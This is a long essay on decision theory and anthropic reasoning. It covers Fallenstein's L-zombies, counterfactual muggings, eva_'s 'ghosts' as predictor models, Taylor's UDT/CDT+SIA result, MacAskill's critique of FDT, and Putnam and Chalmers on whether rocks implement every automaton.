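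Bricker's own solution keeps actuality as an absolute property but makes the concept indexical. Part of understanding "actual" is understanding that it applies to you, so you know trivially that you are actual. On the version he prefers, a merely possible person who thinks "I am actual" is mistaken, even though she may have the same evidence, concepts and powers of reasoning as you. She is not in the right position to know that she is actual. Bricker calls this epistemic chauvinism and accepts it cheerfully. Fallenstein says something very similar, admitting that a slightly altered alter ego would reason the same way and be wrong, "but I'm right". Unlike Bricker, Fallenstein also asks what is lost when both of them follow the same rule.

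Bricker also considers whether merely possible people are zombies, so that being conscious proves you are actual. He calls this suggestion desperate. His merely possible people have bodies like ours, and it would be very strange if moving one electron in a distant galaxy made everybody on Earth unconscious. Fallenstein avoids this problem because an L-zombie has no body. But Fallenstein is still uncomfortable with the idea that a mathematical process explains everything you do, including saying that you are conscious, while consciousness itself requires some extra "magical reality fluid".

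The LessWrong user haskallcurry goes further and takes L-zombies as a reason to deny that running an algorithm can make anything conscious, which would rule out conscious software, including large language models. That doesn't follow from the existence of L-zombies alone. Running a program is a physical event, and someone who thinks simulations are conscious can say that this event produces the consciousness. haskallcurry relies on an argument from another post and admits that it is vaguely formulated.

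Parsons points out that Lewis's doubt depends on assuming that non-actual people are just as real as you are. Everyone agrees that you might not have been actual, but nobody worries about this, just as nobody worries about being a fictional character. By Parsons's standard, L-zombies shouldn't trouble anyone, but they become a problem because a predictor can act on what they would decide.

### A mugging in which the rule does harm

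Fallenstein's version of the counterfactual mugging has higher stakes than Nesov's and a heavily biased coin. Omega tells you that it tossed a coin with a 1/1000 chance of landing heads, and that the coin landed heads. If you now choose A, Omega will create a Friendly AI, which would look after humanity. If you choose B, Omega will destroy humanity.

Before the toss, Omega predicted which option you would choose on heads. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have created the Friendly AI if it had predicted B, and destroyed humanity if it had predicted A. (It would also have destroyed humanity if it couldn't make a confident prediction, so there is nothing to gain from being unpredictable.)

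| Choice on hearing "heads" | If heads (probability 0.001) | If tails (probability 0.999) | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | humanity survives | Omega destroys humanity | 0.001 |
| B | Omega destroys humanity | humanity survives | 0.999 |

If you expected to meet this Omega tomorrow, you would want to turn yourself into someone who chooses B. But if you update on hearing "heads", A saves everyone and B kills everyone.

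Suppose Omega can predict your choice without running a conscious copy of you. Then the version of you who hears "heads" is conscious only if the coin really landed heads. If you reason "I think, therefore I am", you infer from being conscious and hearing "heads" that the coin landed heads, so you choose A.

If the coin landed tails, the version of you who hears "heads" is an L-zombie. It follows the same rule and arrives at A, so Omega predicts A and destroys humanity. Everyone who consciously concludes "the coin landed heads" is still right. But Fallenstein defended the rule by arguing that the L-zombies' mistakes do no harm, and here their mistake kills everybody in 999 cases out of 1,000.

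Fallenstein describes the situation from the point of view of the mathematical process that is your mind. That process exists, as a mathematical object, whichever way the coin lands. So it has no evidence about the coin, and it has to make one decision that counts in both cases. (If Omega did run a conscious copy of you, the copy would not be an L-zombie, and you would have the different worry that you might be the copy, which is closer to what another LessWrong writer, eva_, calls a ghost.)

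This gave Fallenstein a new reason for choosing B. In a 2010 post, Fallenstein had argued that the only reason to choose B is that you would earlier have wanted to turn yourself into someone who does. In one variant, Omega tells you that it tossed the coin a million years ago, and that on tails it would have turned Alpha Centauri purple. You have always known that Alpha Centauri isn't purple, so you would never have had a motive to become someone who chooses B in this situation. According to the 2010 argument, you should therefore choose A.

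By 2014, Fallenstein thought this argument assumed that you know you aren't an L-zombie. If the coin had landed tails, the version of you who remembers an ordinary Alpha Centauri would never have lived, but Omega could still have predicted its choice and acted on the prediction. Like Omega's announcement, your memories of the star don't show that you are being run, because every version of you with those memories will reason from them in the same way, whether anyone runs it or not. Fallenstein thought B was most likely the right choice here too.

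If that is correct, the reason for choosing B no longer depends on what any earlier self wanted, which helps with the question of how early a commitment has to be. A commenter on a later post of Fallenstein's about a similar case also gave a less exotic reply to the 2010 argument. You may always have known the colour, but you didn't know what it implied until Omega told you. Someone who had thought about predictors in general might still have had a motive to commit.

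### Good choices and good news

Fallenstein was also continuing an argument with Dai about human extinction. Robin Hanson's Great Filter is whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter will give rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. We may have a long future if most of the filter is behind us, but probably not if most of it lies ahead. Nick Bostrom hoped that Mars would turn out to be sterile, because fossils there would suggest that the early steps are easy and the hard ones are still to come.

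Dai (2010), in *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, tests this reaction with two decisions. In the first, Omega will toss a fair coin and wipe out humanity if it lands heads. It can do this in one minute or in five years, and you will choose which one day before the five years are up. You should hope that you will choose the later date, since that gives everyone a 50% chance of five more years of life. It would be inconsistent to then choose the earlier date when the time comes.

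In the second, Omega shows you a button. A million years ago it hid a doomsday device in the solar system, predicted whether you would press the button, and tossed a fair coin. On tails, it did nothing. On heads, if it had predicted that you would press the button, it set the device to destroy the Earth right after you press. If it had predicted that you wouldn't, it set the device to destroy the Earth immediately.

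An agent that updates on the Earth's survival won't press, because it concludes that the device didn't go off a million years ago and that pressing can only do harm. Let *H* be the value of everything that has happened on Earth in the last million years and *F* the value of everything still to come if the Earth survives. Pressing is worth *H* + *F*/2, because history up to now happens either way and the future happens only on tails. Refusing is worth (*H* + *F*)/2, because both happen only on tails. Pressing is therefore better by *H*/2, as long as *H* is positive, which Dai regards as a safe assumption. The updating agent overlooks the case where the coin landed heads, Omega predicted a refusal, and the agent never lived.

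Dai concludes that if we would rationally choose a late filter over an early one, it makes no sense to call a late filter bad news. Fallenstein agrees that you should press the button but thinks you shouldn't be happy to learn that the filter is late. A commenter under Dai's post explains how both can be right. Other things being equal, a late coin toss is better than an early one. But we already know that we survived any early toss, and an early toss that we know came up tails is better than a late one that might come up either way.

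Dai partly conceded in the discussion, admitting to not really knowing why we call anything good or bad news. The answer made very little practical difference, and the remaining disagreement was mostly about how to feel. Hanson wanted to devote a lot of resources to preventing late filters, and Dai thought UDT could justify this too, because copies of us are more common in universes where the filter comes late.

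Fallenstein's advice in the mugging is to choose B and be deeply sad about it. Being cheerful would do no good, even though choosing B seems very likely to have saved humanity. If the coin landed heads, a conscious person would feel cheerful just as Omega destroys humanity. If it landed tails, humanity is saved, but the cheerfulness belongs to an L-zombie and nobody feels it. Cheerfulness also doesn't match what the conscious person has reason to believe.

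On this view, you should form beliefs and have feelings according to your updated probabilities, but act according to the original ones. Fallenstein expects that a well-designed AI would make its decisions without reasoning like "I compute, therefore I am", and thinks the right way for humans to act doesn't involve it either. The updated probabilities still matter to Fallenstein, who wants to know, for its own sake, what the physical world is probably like. This is a modest and rather appealing defence of believing in your own existence, though it means giving up the idea that the belief is there to guide your decisions.

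Feeling and acting may also be less separate than they seem. An L-zombie's moods are harmless only because Omega ignores them. A different Omega might save humanity on tails if and only if it predicts that you would be cheerful on heads. Your mood would then affect humanity exactly as your choice does in the original problem, so by Fallenstein's reasoning you should be cheerful if you can.

### Does a procedure have an output if nobody runs it?

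A commenter objected that an L-zombie can't do anything unless somebody runs it, at which point it is no longer an L-zombie. If that is right, no L-zombie ever concluded or chose anything, and it is hard to see how one could endanger humanity.

Another commenter replied that Omega doesn't need to run you to know what you would do. It could read what you have written online about the counterfactual mugging and be fairly confident that you would pay. The first kind of objector argued that working out what a program would output is a way of running it. If Bob has a tool that calculates what JavaScript code would output if something ran it, then he has a JavaScript interpreter, even if he says he doesn't.

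This is convincing when the prediction reproduces every step of the program, but many predictions don't. If you know that a program has turned 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200, you can guess without seeing the code that it would turn 10,000 into 20,000. You would be running your own model of the program, which could be much simpler than the original. You can also read a program and see that it would launch nuclear missiles, without launching any. Fallenstein's mugging requires only a predictor that stops short of reproducing your conscious thoughts, and the objectors give no reason to think this is impossible. How accurate such a predictor could be is an open question.

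The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a program's "output". One side compares an L-zombie to π, which has a googolth digit whether or not anybody calculates it. The other compares it to a calculator that nobody ever switches on, which will never display the sum of 6 and 9. On the second view, the program would have an output if it were run, but it doesn't have one. A commenter added that statisticians have worked with such counterfactuals for almost a century, for instance when they ask how a plot of land would have done with a different fertiliser.

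The second view leads to a more serious criticism of Fallenstein. The claim that an L-zombie wrongly concludes that it is conscious combines two situations. It takes the program's conclusion from a situation where somebody runs the program, and its lack of consciousness from one where nobody does. In any single situation, the program either thinks "I am conscious" and is right, or doesn't think anything, so nobody ever has the thought and is mistaken.

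That criticism seems correct, and it makes "I think, therefore I am" safer than Fallenstein claimed. The rule never produces a false thought, so it doesn't need the defence that its false thoughts are harmless. But the survival figures in the mugging stay the same, because Omega acts on what you would choose if you heard "heads", and both sides agree that there is a fact about that. Before the toss, choosing B still gives humanity a 0.999 chance of survival, even if L-zombies don't exist, think or decide.

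The criticism does remove Fallenstein's extra reason for using that figure, which was that you should reason as if you don't know how the coin landed because, as a mathematical process, you really don't know. If anyone who is thinking must be running, then you do know, because you are thinking and have heard "heads". Choosing B would again mean deferring to a less informed self, and you would need one of the usual reasons to do that. The criticism matters most for the Alpha Centauri variant, because you apparently never had a motive to commit there, and Fallenstein introduced L-zombies to take the place of one.

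### Do you care whether you exist?

Another commenter questions whether physical existence has the importance that Fallenstein gives it. They would be mildly surprised if there were any metaphysically significant "reality fluid", because people in a universe without it would have the same evidence for it that we do. This is close to Lewis's argument against absolute actuality. The commenter suspects that what "really exists" depends at least partly on what you care about, and asks whether your preferences refer to your own physical existence.

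Suppose your experience does show that you exist, and you don't care what happens in any world where the mind now making this decision doesn't physically exist. After hearing "heads", you want A. The version of you in the tails branch wants you to be someone who chooses B. The commenter calls this a straightforward conflict of values between two copies, which they can resolve by bargaining in the usual way.

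It is hard to see how the two could bargain in a single mugging. Omega asks only the person who hears "heads" to choose, so the person in the tails branch has nothing to offer in return. They could strike a deal if their roles were reversed in other muggings, or if they agreed before the toss, when neither knew which branch they would be in. With the 1/1000 coin, almost any agreement made before the toss would favour B.

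If a decision-maker's preferences don't refer to their own existence, the commenter sees no clear reason why it should matter whether they physically exist. Most people's preferences about humanity's survival are probably like this. They would want humanity to survive even in a world where they had never been born, so they can compare 0.999 with 0.001 without first deciding whether they are L-zombies.

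Preferences about money may be different, but the restriction needed to justify refusing Nesov's Omega is peculiar. The person in the heads branch who would collect the $10,000 is you in every ordinary sense, differing only in what happened after the toss. In a later post, Fallenstein described an agent that cares only about worlds where the version of it making the decision is conscious. Such an agent wouldn't care about a version of itself that was exactly the same until five seconds ago, and Fallenstein doubts that any of us has such preferences.

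Under the same post, Dai asked about an intermediate case, an agent that cares somewhat about worlds where it doesn't exist as a conscious observer, but less than about other worlds. Suppose the prize on heads in Nesov's mugging is $101 instead of $10,000. A fully updateless agent still pays the $100, for an average gain of 50 cents. An agent that values a dollar in the other branch at less than about 99 cents will refuse.

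## Allowing that you may be the predictor's model

UDT and Fallenstein's argument both imply that you should act for the sake of a branch you seem to know you aren't in. In *Decision Theory but also Ghosts*, eva_ doesn't see why a less informed version of yourself should have a veto over your actions. eva_ still recommends paying Omega, but does so by denying that you know which branch you are in. You could be the predictor's model of you, and if you are, your choice has ordinary effects that count under causal decision theory.

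### A model's choice has ordinary effects

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates you and you are the simulated person, taking only box B causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. Aaronson used this in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005) to explain how your decision can affect the contents of the box without causation running backwards in time.

Neal argued in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that the only plausible way to predict people so accurately would be to measure their brains and simulate them on a very powerful computer. According to functionalism, a mind depends on how its parts work together, not on what they are made of. If so, the simulation is a second conscious being, and you can't know that you aren't it.

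Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out what CDT recommends if you think you are equally likely to be the real person or the simulation. As the simulation, you gain $1,000,000 by one-boxing. As the real person, you lose $1,000. One-boxing is therefore ahead by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that two-boxing is no longer better in every case if you might be the simulation, because two-boxing is always better for the real person but one-boxing is always better for the simulated one.

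eva_ extends the idea to much cruder predictions. A ghost, in eva_'s sense, has an experience but no physical existence, though it may believe that it exists physically. Examples include characters in stories, the people inside a predictor's hypothetical scenarios, and the readers whom eva_ imagined while writing the post.

A commenter objected that ghosts are as physical as anyone else, since your model of another person runs on your brain. That seems right, and the proposal depends on it, because something with no physical existence couldn't cause Omega to do anything. But the body that the ghost thinks it has and the money that it thinks it sees don't exist. A ghost is better understood as a real process that is mistaken about its surroundings, unlike an L-zombie, which nobody runs.

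eva_ thinks ghosts also help when you observe something that your own policy should have prevented. Suppose you always ignore threats, and nobody threatens people who ignore them. Then somebody threatens you. According to eva_, an FDT agent now needs three beliefs that can't all be true: people who ignore threats don't receive any, you ignore threats, and you have received one. An agent that might be a ghost can doubt the last of these. Perhaps nobody has threatened you yet, and somebody is still imagining how you would respond. You then have an ordinary causal reason to ignore the threat, which is that doing so makes a real one less likely. eva_ concludes that it may be "easier to believe you don't exist" than to make sense of logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would follow if your decision procedure had a different output.

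If you suspect you are a predictor's model, you also have to guess which predictor is modeling you. Suppose you are as likely to be No-mega's model as Omega's, and No-mega pays $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. Then the two prizes cancel out and you should keep your $100.

### Whether you could find out that you are real

eva_ argues that no evidence could rule out your being a ghost. A valid argument should lead you to the truth, or at least move you towards it on average. But a predictor who wants to know what you will do has to model the arguments that would convince you. If one of them convinces you that you are real, it will convince your ghost too, and the ghost will be wrong.

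eva_ argues that you could be a simulation even if your experience seems far too detailed for anyone to bother simulating, because the simulation needn't contain the details. It could be a crude program that always answers "yes" when it checks whether it can see any. The people in eva_'s mental models are crude too, and none of them observes anything that would reveal this.

You might instead choose a secret password, such as "potato", never do anything that would reveal it, and conclude that you are real because you know the password and the predictor can't. eva_ replies that the predictor's model of you could have a different password and be just as sure of it. If you would cheat because you know your password, the model will do the same with its own, and the predictor will correctly expect you to cheat.

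The reply about the password is convincing, but part of it doesn't depend on evidence about whether one is real. Even someone with perfect proof of being real would lose out if the predictor expected them to cheat once they had that proof. This is a reason not to adopt a policy of cheating, and UDT already gives reasons of this sort.

The reply about detail is weaker. A drunk man may be sure that he is sober, but that doesn't stop sober people from knowing that they are. Similarly, a crude ghost may wrongly believe that it has rich experiences, but you may still be able to tell whether you have them.

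*Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes two things you could mean by saying you are certain that you aren't a simulation. You could mean that you know which of several similar observers you are, or that no simulation could have experiences like yours. If a simulation could have them, having them isn't reliable evidence that you aren't one. But you might have impersonal grounds for thinking that none could, such as a theory of what simulations can experience. Most people would say they have such grounds if the predictor does its calculations on scratch paper. eva_'s argument is therefore strongest for detailed simulations. For crude ones, it needs the further claim that your only evidence is your *belief* that your experience is rich.

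eva_ tried predicting how LessWrong users would react to the post, and only 21% of the imagined users came to think they might be imaginary.

### How real the model has to be

Someone who accepts that they could be a ghost may still think it very unlikely. eva_ answers that this doesn't matter, "not even a little bit". Your preferences are about reality, and a ghost's decisions have effects in reality. If your ghosts have very little reality, they have "correspondingly enormous leverage". A decision's importance depends on how real its consequences are, regardless of how real you are when you make it. eva_ asks only that you don't give your ghosts a weight of exactly zero.

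The counterfactual mugging is a good test of this claim. Suppose Omega models you only if the coin lands heads. Anyone who hears "tails" is then either the real person in the tails branch or the model in the heads branch. Let the model count *r* times as much as a real person when you work out who you probably are. Your credence, or degree of belief, that you are the model is then *r*/(1 + *r*), and paying gains you on average

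($10,000 × *r* − $100) / (1 + *r*).

| *r* | Credence that you are the model | Expected gain from paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $4,950 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | $818 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | $0 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | −$90 |

Paying is better only if 10,000*r* is more than 100, so *r* has to be more than 0.01. How real the model is therefore matters, contrary to the claim that it doesn't. The model's leverage is $10,000 however small *r* is, so it can't make up for a very small *r*.

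In eva_'s worked example, you should pay whenever the prize is bigger than the payment. But the example gives a weight of 0.5 each to your being the real person and your being the model, which assumes that *r* is 1.

Leverage sometimes compensates for a low credence. Suppose you play Newcomb's problem every day for a million days, forget each game overnight, and face a predictor who bases every prediction on a single simulation. Your chance of being the simulation is about one in a million, but if it one-boxes, the predictor fills a million boxes. One-boxing therefore has an expected benefit of about $1,000,000 and an expected cost of about $1,000. The large number of real games both lowers your credence that you are the simulation and increases the simulation's influence.

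A low value of *r* can also reflect doubt about whether Omega modelled you at all. A low *r* is harmless in this case, because UDT itself recommends paying only if *q*, the probability that Omega's prediction depends on what you would do, is above 0.01. eva_ allows for this doubt, and also for predictors whose ghost of you controls only part of the prediction.

If you are sure that Omega has modelled you perfectly but give the model less weight because it is less real than a person, UDT still recommends paying, while CDT with a small enough *r* recommends refusing. CDT's answer then depends on how real the model is, which the proposal was supposed to make irrelevant.

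eva_ could insist that only consequences count, and weight each possible decision by the probability of the branch where its effects occur. But that is just Nesov's sum, and your doubt about being real no longer plays any part in it.

### Credences that agree with UDT

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Jessica Taylor, 2016) describes credences that avoid this conflict. Taylor considers a simple kind of game in which, at each step, the agent is in some state, sees an observation that may not reveal which state it is, and chooses an action. The agent remembers nothing from earlier steps, so it can respond only to what it sees now. The game ends after a finite number of steps on average, and the final state determines the agent's utility. To model the mugging as such a game, Taylor assumes that Omega predicts you by running a copy of you, and counts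 the copy's decision as one of the agent's own steps.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your credence in being in each state that looks like your present one is proportional to the expected number of times the agent will be in that state. In the mugging, there is a 0.5 chance that a copy hears "tails" and a 0.5 chance that the real person does, so *r* is 1. If Omega runs its copy before the toss, there is also a copy in the tails branch whose choice changes nothing. Each of the three positions then gets a credence of 1/3, and the expected value of paying is $3,300 higher than that of refusing.

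Taylor proves that if a policy is the best one to choose in advance, a CDT agent with SIA credences who expects to follow it will have no reason to deviate. To see why, imagine making a policy slightly more likely to pay on hearing "tails". To find the effect on your prospects before the game, you take the gain from paying in each state, multiply it by the expected number of times you will be in that state, and add up the results. A CDT agent with SIA credences calculates the same sum, apart from a constant factor. If the sum favoured a change, the original policy wouldn't have been the best one. (A commenter traced the result to the 1997 paper in which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the problem of the absent-minded driver.)

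With other credences, CDT can go wrong. Cooper and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right only 75% of the time. It tosses a coin, and on heads it fills box B at random, while on tails it simulates you and acts on the result. You could be any of three people: the real person after heads, the real person after tails, or the simulation. SIA gives each a credence of 1/3. A rival rule, halfing, gives each side of the coin 1/2 and then splits the tails half equally between the two people there, so your credence in being the simulation is only 1/4.

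When the prize in box B is $1,000,000, both rules favour one-boxing. If the prize is only $2,500, the policy of one-boxing is worth $1,875 and the policy of two-boxing $1,625. A CDT agent with SIA credences then calculates that one-boxing is about $167 better, while one that uses halfing calculates that it is $125 worse.

This doesn't show that SIA credences are the true ones. A commenter under Taylor's post argues that EDT combined with halfing agrees with the best policy in a similar way, because EDT treats all your copies as choosing together. The credence you need therefore depends on which decision theory you use it with, which is odd if the credence is supposed to tell you who you probably are.

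The result also doesn't guarantee that a CDT agent will find the best policy. Suppose that on heads Omega runs two copies of you, and gives you the $10,000 only if both would pay. If you expect to refuse, paying does no good even if you are a copy, because the other copy will refuse. A CDT agent will therefore pay or refuse, whichever it expects to do. UDT picks the better policy, but CDT gives no way to choose between them. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins that Cooper and colleagues analyse, a CDT agent with these credences has no reason to deviate from even the worst available policy.

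How real the model is depends mostly on the condition that Omega runs a copy and that the copy counts as you. Setting *r* to 1 follows from that description of the game. Someone who thinks the model is less real than they are, or isn't a person at all, rejects the description.

### If the model isn't conscious

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) objects that you are conscious and we can stipulate that the model isn't, so you know you aren't the model.

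In the comments on the original post, eva_ said ghosts don't need to be conscious after all. They only need to believe they are, because then your own belief that you are conscious doesn't prove you aren't a ghost. Another commenter replied that you can doubt a philosophical concept of consciousness without being able to doubt your own experience. They didn't settle the question, and it probably won't be settled in a discussion of decision theory.

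One might also reply that the stipulation would spoil the prediction. If you refuse to pay because you notice that you are conscious, an unconscious model might choose differently, since it has no consciousness to notice. But a competent predictor could allow for this by building a model that always registers itself as conscious and reasons from that premise. The model would then refuse for the same apparent reason as you, and the prediction would be correct.

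If you are certain that the model has no experiences, the objection seems to succeed. You are then in the position of the conscious person in Fallenstein's mugging, who knows how the coin landed, and under CDT you should keep your money. Doubt about whether you are real can't replace UDT in such a case.

Outside a thought experiment, though, you could rarely stipulate how a predictor works. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that Omega's model is conscious as you are. This has the same effect as setting *r* to 0.1, and paying is ahead by $818. You can therefore agree with Bentham's Bulldog that no unconscious model could be you, and still pay. But you would need a view about which machines are conscious to decide what to do with $100, and much of the appeal of these proposals was that they didn't require one.

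### If the model has interests of its own

Bentham's Bulldog also points out that decision theory generally assumes self-interest. If you are the model, you should care about what happens to the model, not about the real person's money.

eva_ considers a similar objection and asks how far this selfishness goes. Did you spend all your money yesterday because today's version of you was somebody else? Suppose somebody tosses a coin, hides the result, and offers both heads-you and tails-you a tiny sum to betray the other. If you exclude other versions of yourself, you accept in both cases and end up worse off. eva_ suggests changing yourself so that all your versions try to maximise their combined utility, "perhaps weighted by realness or something". Degrees of reality have thus come back by another route.

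These examples show that extreme selfishness is a bad trait to have before you know which version of yourself you are, but not that a model should help the real person. Heads-you and tails-you each benefit from the other's restraint, while a model that Omega is about to delete has nothing to gain from anyone else's restraint.

A better reply is that much of what people want isn't selfish in this way. If Omega offers to give the $10,000 to a hospital, a model that cares about the patients has as much reason to pay as you do. Taylor's result assumes something similar, because the agent has one utility function over final outcomes and the copy has no separate payoff.

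If you are partly selfish, let *s* be how much you would care about the real person's money if you were the model, as a fraction of how much you care about it as the real person. Paying is then better only if 10,000 × *r* × *s* is more than 100. Only the product of *r* and *s* matters, so refusing doesn't show whether you thought you were unlikely to be the model or thought that, as the model, you wouldn't care.

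A predictor could also give the model something of its own to care about. One commenter suggests simulating people and rewarding or punishing the simulations directly. For example, if a model refuses, Omega might give it a simulated holiday that it values as much as $20,000. An agent that may be the model then has a reason to refuse, and if it does, the real person gets nothing on heads.

eva_ calls this a valid complaint. The answer, eva_ suggests, must be that coherent preferences can only be about reality, because if unreal rewards motivate you, unreal rewards are all you will ever get. But eva_ admits that this argument also has to convince the ghost, who is sure that she is real. (In a case called Bomb, the ghost would even have to accept a painful simulated death to save the real person a small amount of money.)

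If the model is conscious and enjoys its holiday, the reward is real, because something good has happened on a computer in this world. A UDT agent who cares about simulated people would count it too. If the model isn't conscious, it can't enjoy anything, but then you may be able to tell that you aren't the model. eva_ needs a model that is enough like you for you to mistake yourself for it, but whose own welfare never gives it a reason to choose differently from you. Some predictors may use models like that, but the definition of a predictor doesn't require them to.

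### If the predictor runs no model

A predictor might not simulate anyone. Neal's claim that accurate prediction requires simulation is plausible for someone who is undecided and hard to read, but a predictor that is right 75% of the time might need only a questionnaire. eva_ would say that even a rough prediction contains a ghost. Another commenter agrees that rocks and calculators contain no ghost of you, but asks how faint a ghost can get before there is none. The answer depends on what makes a process a model of you.

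Bentham's Bulldog describes a case aimed at FDT that is also awkward for ghosts. A gene has a 99.9% correlation with two-boxing. One predictor checks whether you have the gene. Another simulates you and makes mistakes in exactly the cases where the gene is misleading, so the two always predict the same thing. Each puts $3,000 in the first box if it predicts you will take only that box, and the second box always holds $1,000.

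A CDT agent that gives equal credence to being the simulation takes one box from the simulating predictor, since half of $3,000 is more than half of $1,000. The same agent takes both boxes from the predictor that reads genes, because it can't be a gene. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it's obvious that your answer shouldn't depend on which of two methods the predictor used if the methods always agree. Causal decision theorists can reply that it should, because a simulated choice causes the prediction while a gene is only correlated with your choice, and that distinction is the reason for having CDT.

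eva_ also discusses a trading partner who doesn't know you well enough to model you individually, but knows what sorts of agent you might be. Some of these always cooperate, some always defect, and some simulate the others before deciding. If there are enough unconditional cooperators to win the partner's trust, eva_ says you should defect and take the profit. If there are too many defectors, trust is impossible. In between, the simulating agents can win the partner's trust by cooperating together. They have a reason to do so, because none of them knows which agent actually exists, and each of them might be the one who benefits. This is easier if the possible agents are similar, and eva_ doesn't expect it to work with strangers who could want almost anything.

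Cooper and colleagues suggest that you might identify with the prediction even if no simulation produced it. If something is certain to act exactly as you do, perhaps you should treat it as a copy of yourself, whatever it is made of. When the connection is looser, they weight each part of the environment that depends on your policy, based on how its behaviour shifts when you change the policy slightly. If this dependence is smooth, a CDT agent with the resulting credences has no reason to deviate from the best policy.

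The predictor with 75% accuracy shows how this works. You can give yourself a credence of 1/2 of being the prediction, on the understanding that choosing one box as the prediction raises the chance of the million by only 50 percentage points. One-boxing is then ahead by

0.5 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $249,500.

In the story about the coin and the simulation, your credence was 1/3 instead, which puts one-boxing ahead by about $332,667. Both calculations favour one box, and Cooper and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of weights are possible. Asking which credence is correct would be a mistake, because on this approach the credence only helps to record how strongly the prediction depends on your policy. The approach can therefore do without a simulation, but you also no longer seriously suspect that you are one.

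The method fails if the predictor's behaviour can jump suddenly as you change your policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, no reasonable credences make the best policy acceptable to a CDT agent. Reasonable credences, by their definition, give some weight to being an exact copy of yourself if one might exist, and none to situations that have no chance of arising.

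## Deciding what counts as a second instance of your procedure

An FDT agent can be certain that it is the real person in front of the boxes and still take only one, provided it believes that the predictor's model carries out the same procedure. FDT therefore needs a way to tell which other things in the world carry out the agent's procedure.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. You and your twin, in separate rooms, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If you both cooperate, you each get $1,000,000, and if you both defect, you each get $1,000. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever your twin does, defecting earns you an extra $1,000, so a CDT agent defects, and so does its twin. An FDT agent notices that both twins are following the same reasoning and asks how that reasoning should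 end. It cooperates, as does its twin, and each gets $1,000,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the connection between the twins subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Systems can also be correlated without this dependence. Suppose calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner of the Paris calculator had bought a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink. When an FDT agent imagines choosing differently, it changes everything that subjunctively depends on its procedure's output and holds everything else fixed.

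Before FDT can recommend anything, then, someone has to work out which of the things that correlate with your choice depend on your procedure. In the formal version of the theory, the agent simply receives a graph with this information. Yudkowsky and Soares say that learning how to draw the graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. (The agent also has to reason about what would follow if its procedure had an output that it doesn't have, a separate difficulty that Kocurek thinks rarely arises for human agents.)

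### Two calculators and a minus sign

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that nobody could draw the graph correctly, because there is no fact for it to represent. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign where you would expect none and omits it where you would expect one. If you type in 6288 + 1048, the foreign calculator displays −7336.

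If the minus sign means there what it means here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then negates the result, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If people in that country write a minus sign in front of positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks we really have only two physical processes. Which algorithm each one runs depends on how somebody interprets its inputs and outputs.

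The same doubt applies to a predictor that simulates you. Suppose Omega's simulation ends by lighting one of two lamps. The simulation ran your procedure if the left lamp means "one-box", but it ran a procedure that always does the opposite of yours if the left lamp means "two-box". MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends one-boxing on one interpretation and two-boxing on the other, and that the choice between them is arbitrary.

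He thinks the best reply would be a convincing account of when two physical processes run the same algorithm. But he expects that under most such accounts, too many processes would match. If a process in the US economy happened to match an FDT agent's decision procedure, the agent would have to imagine a different economy whenever it imagined choosing differently, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to which box it should take.

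### Rocks and walls that run every program

The worry about too many matches is older than FDT. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Chalmers sets out this argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

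The states of a rock can be matched to those of a machine that alternates between states A and B. Radiation from its surroundings keeps altering the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, and each of the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 has its own set of states. If we call the states from the odd-numbered minutes "a" and those from the even-numbered minutes "b", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the machine goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any automaton without inputs. If having a mind is a matter of implementing the right automaton, then rocks would seem to have minds.

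In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) similarly claimed that the wall behind his back was implementing the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper complaint was that people assign computational states rather than discover them in the physics. An engineer, for example, decides which of two voltages will count as a 1. The same complaint arises with MacAskill's calculators.

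Chalmers answers Putnam by requiring an implementation to match what the machine would have done as well as what it did. If conditions around the rock had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state that was neither a nor b. A real alternating machine goes from A to B however it got into A. If the machine also has a rule that takes C to D, the rock needs a state for C that would lead to a state for D, even if the machine never reaches C.

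Chalmers goes on to show that this requirement isn't enough. Any object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where you set it satisfies the requirement for every automaton without inputs. Adding inputs excludes more objects but still gives odd results. For example, a device that outputs 0 whatever you type, if fitted with a dial and a record of everything typed so far, implements a program that tests whether each number is prime and outputs 0 either way.

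Chalmers therefore turns to machines whose states have many parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object and respond correctly to every combination of the others. To fake such a machine with three parts, an object would have to triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers admits that these fakes are still logically possible and that his account ought to exclude them, but it already excludes any rock or wall we are likely to encounter.

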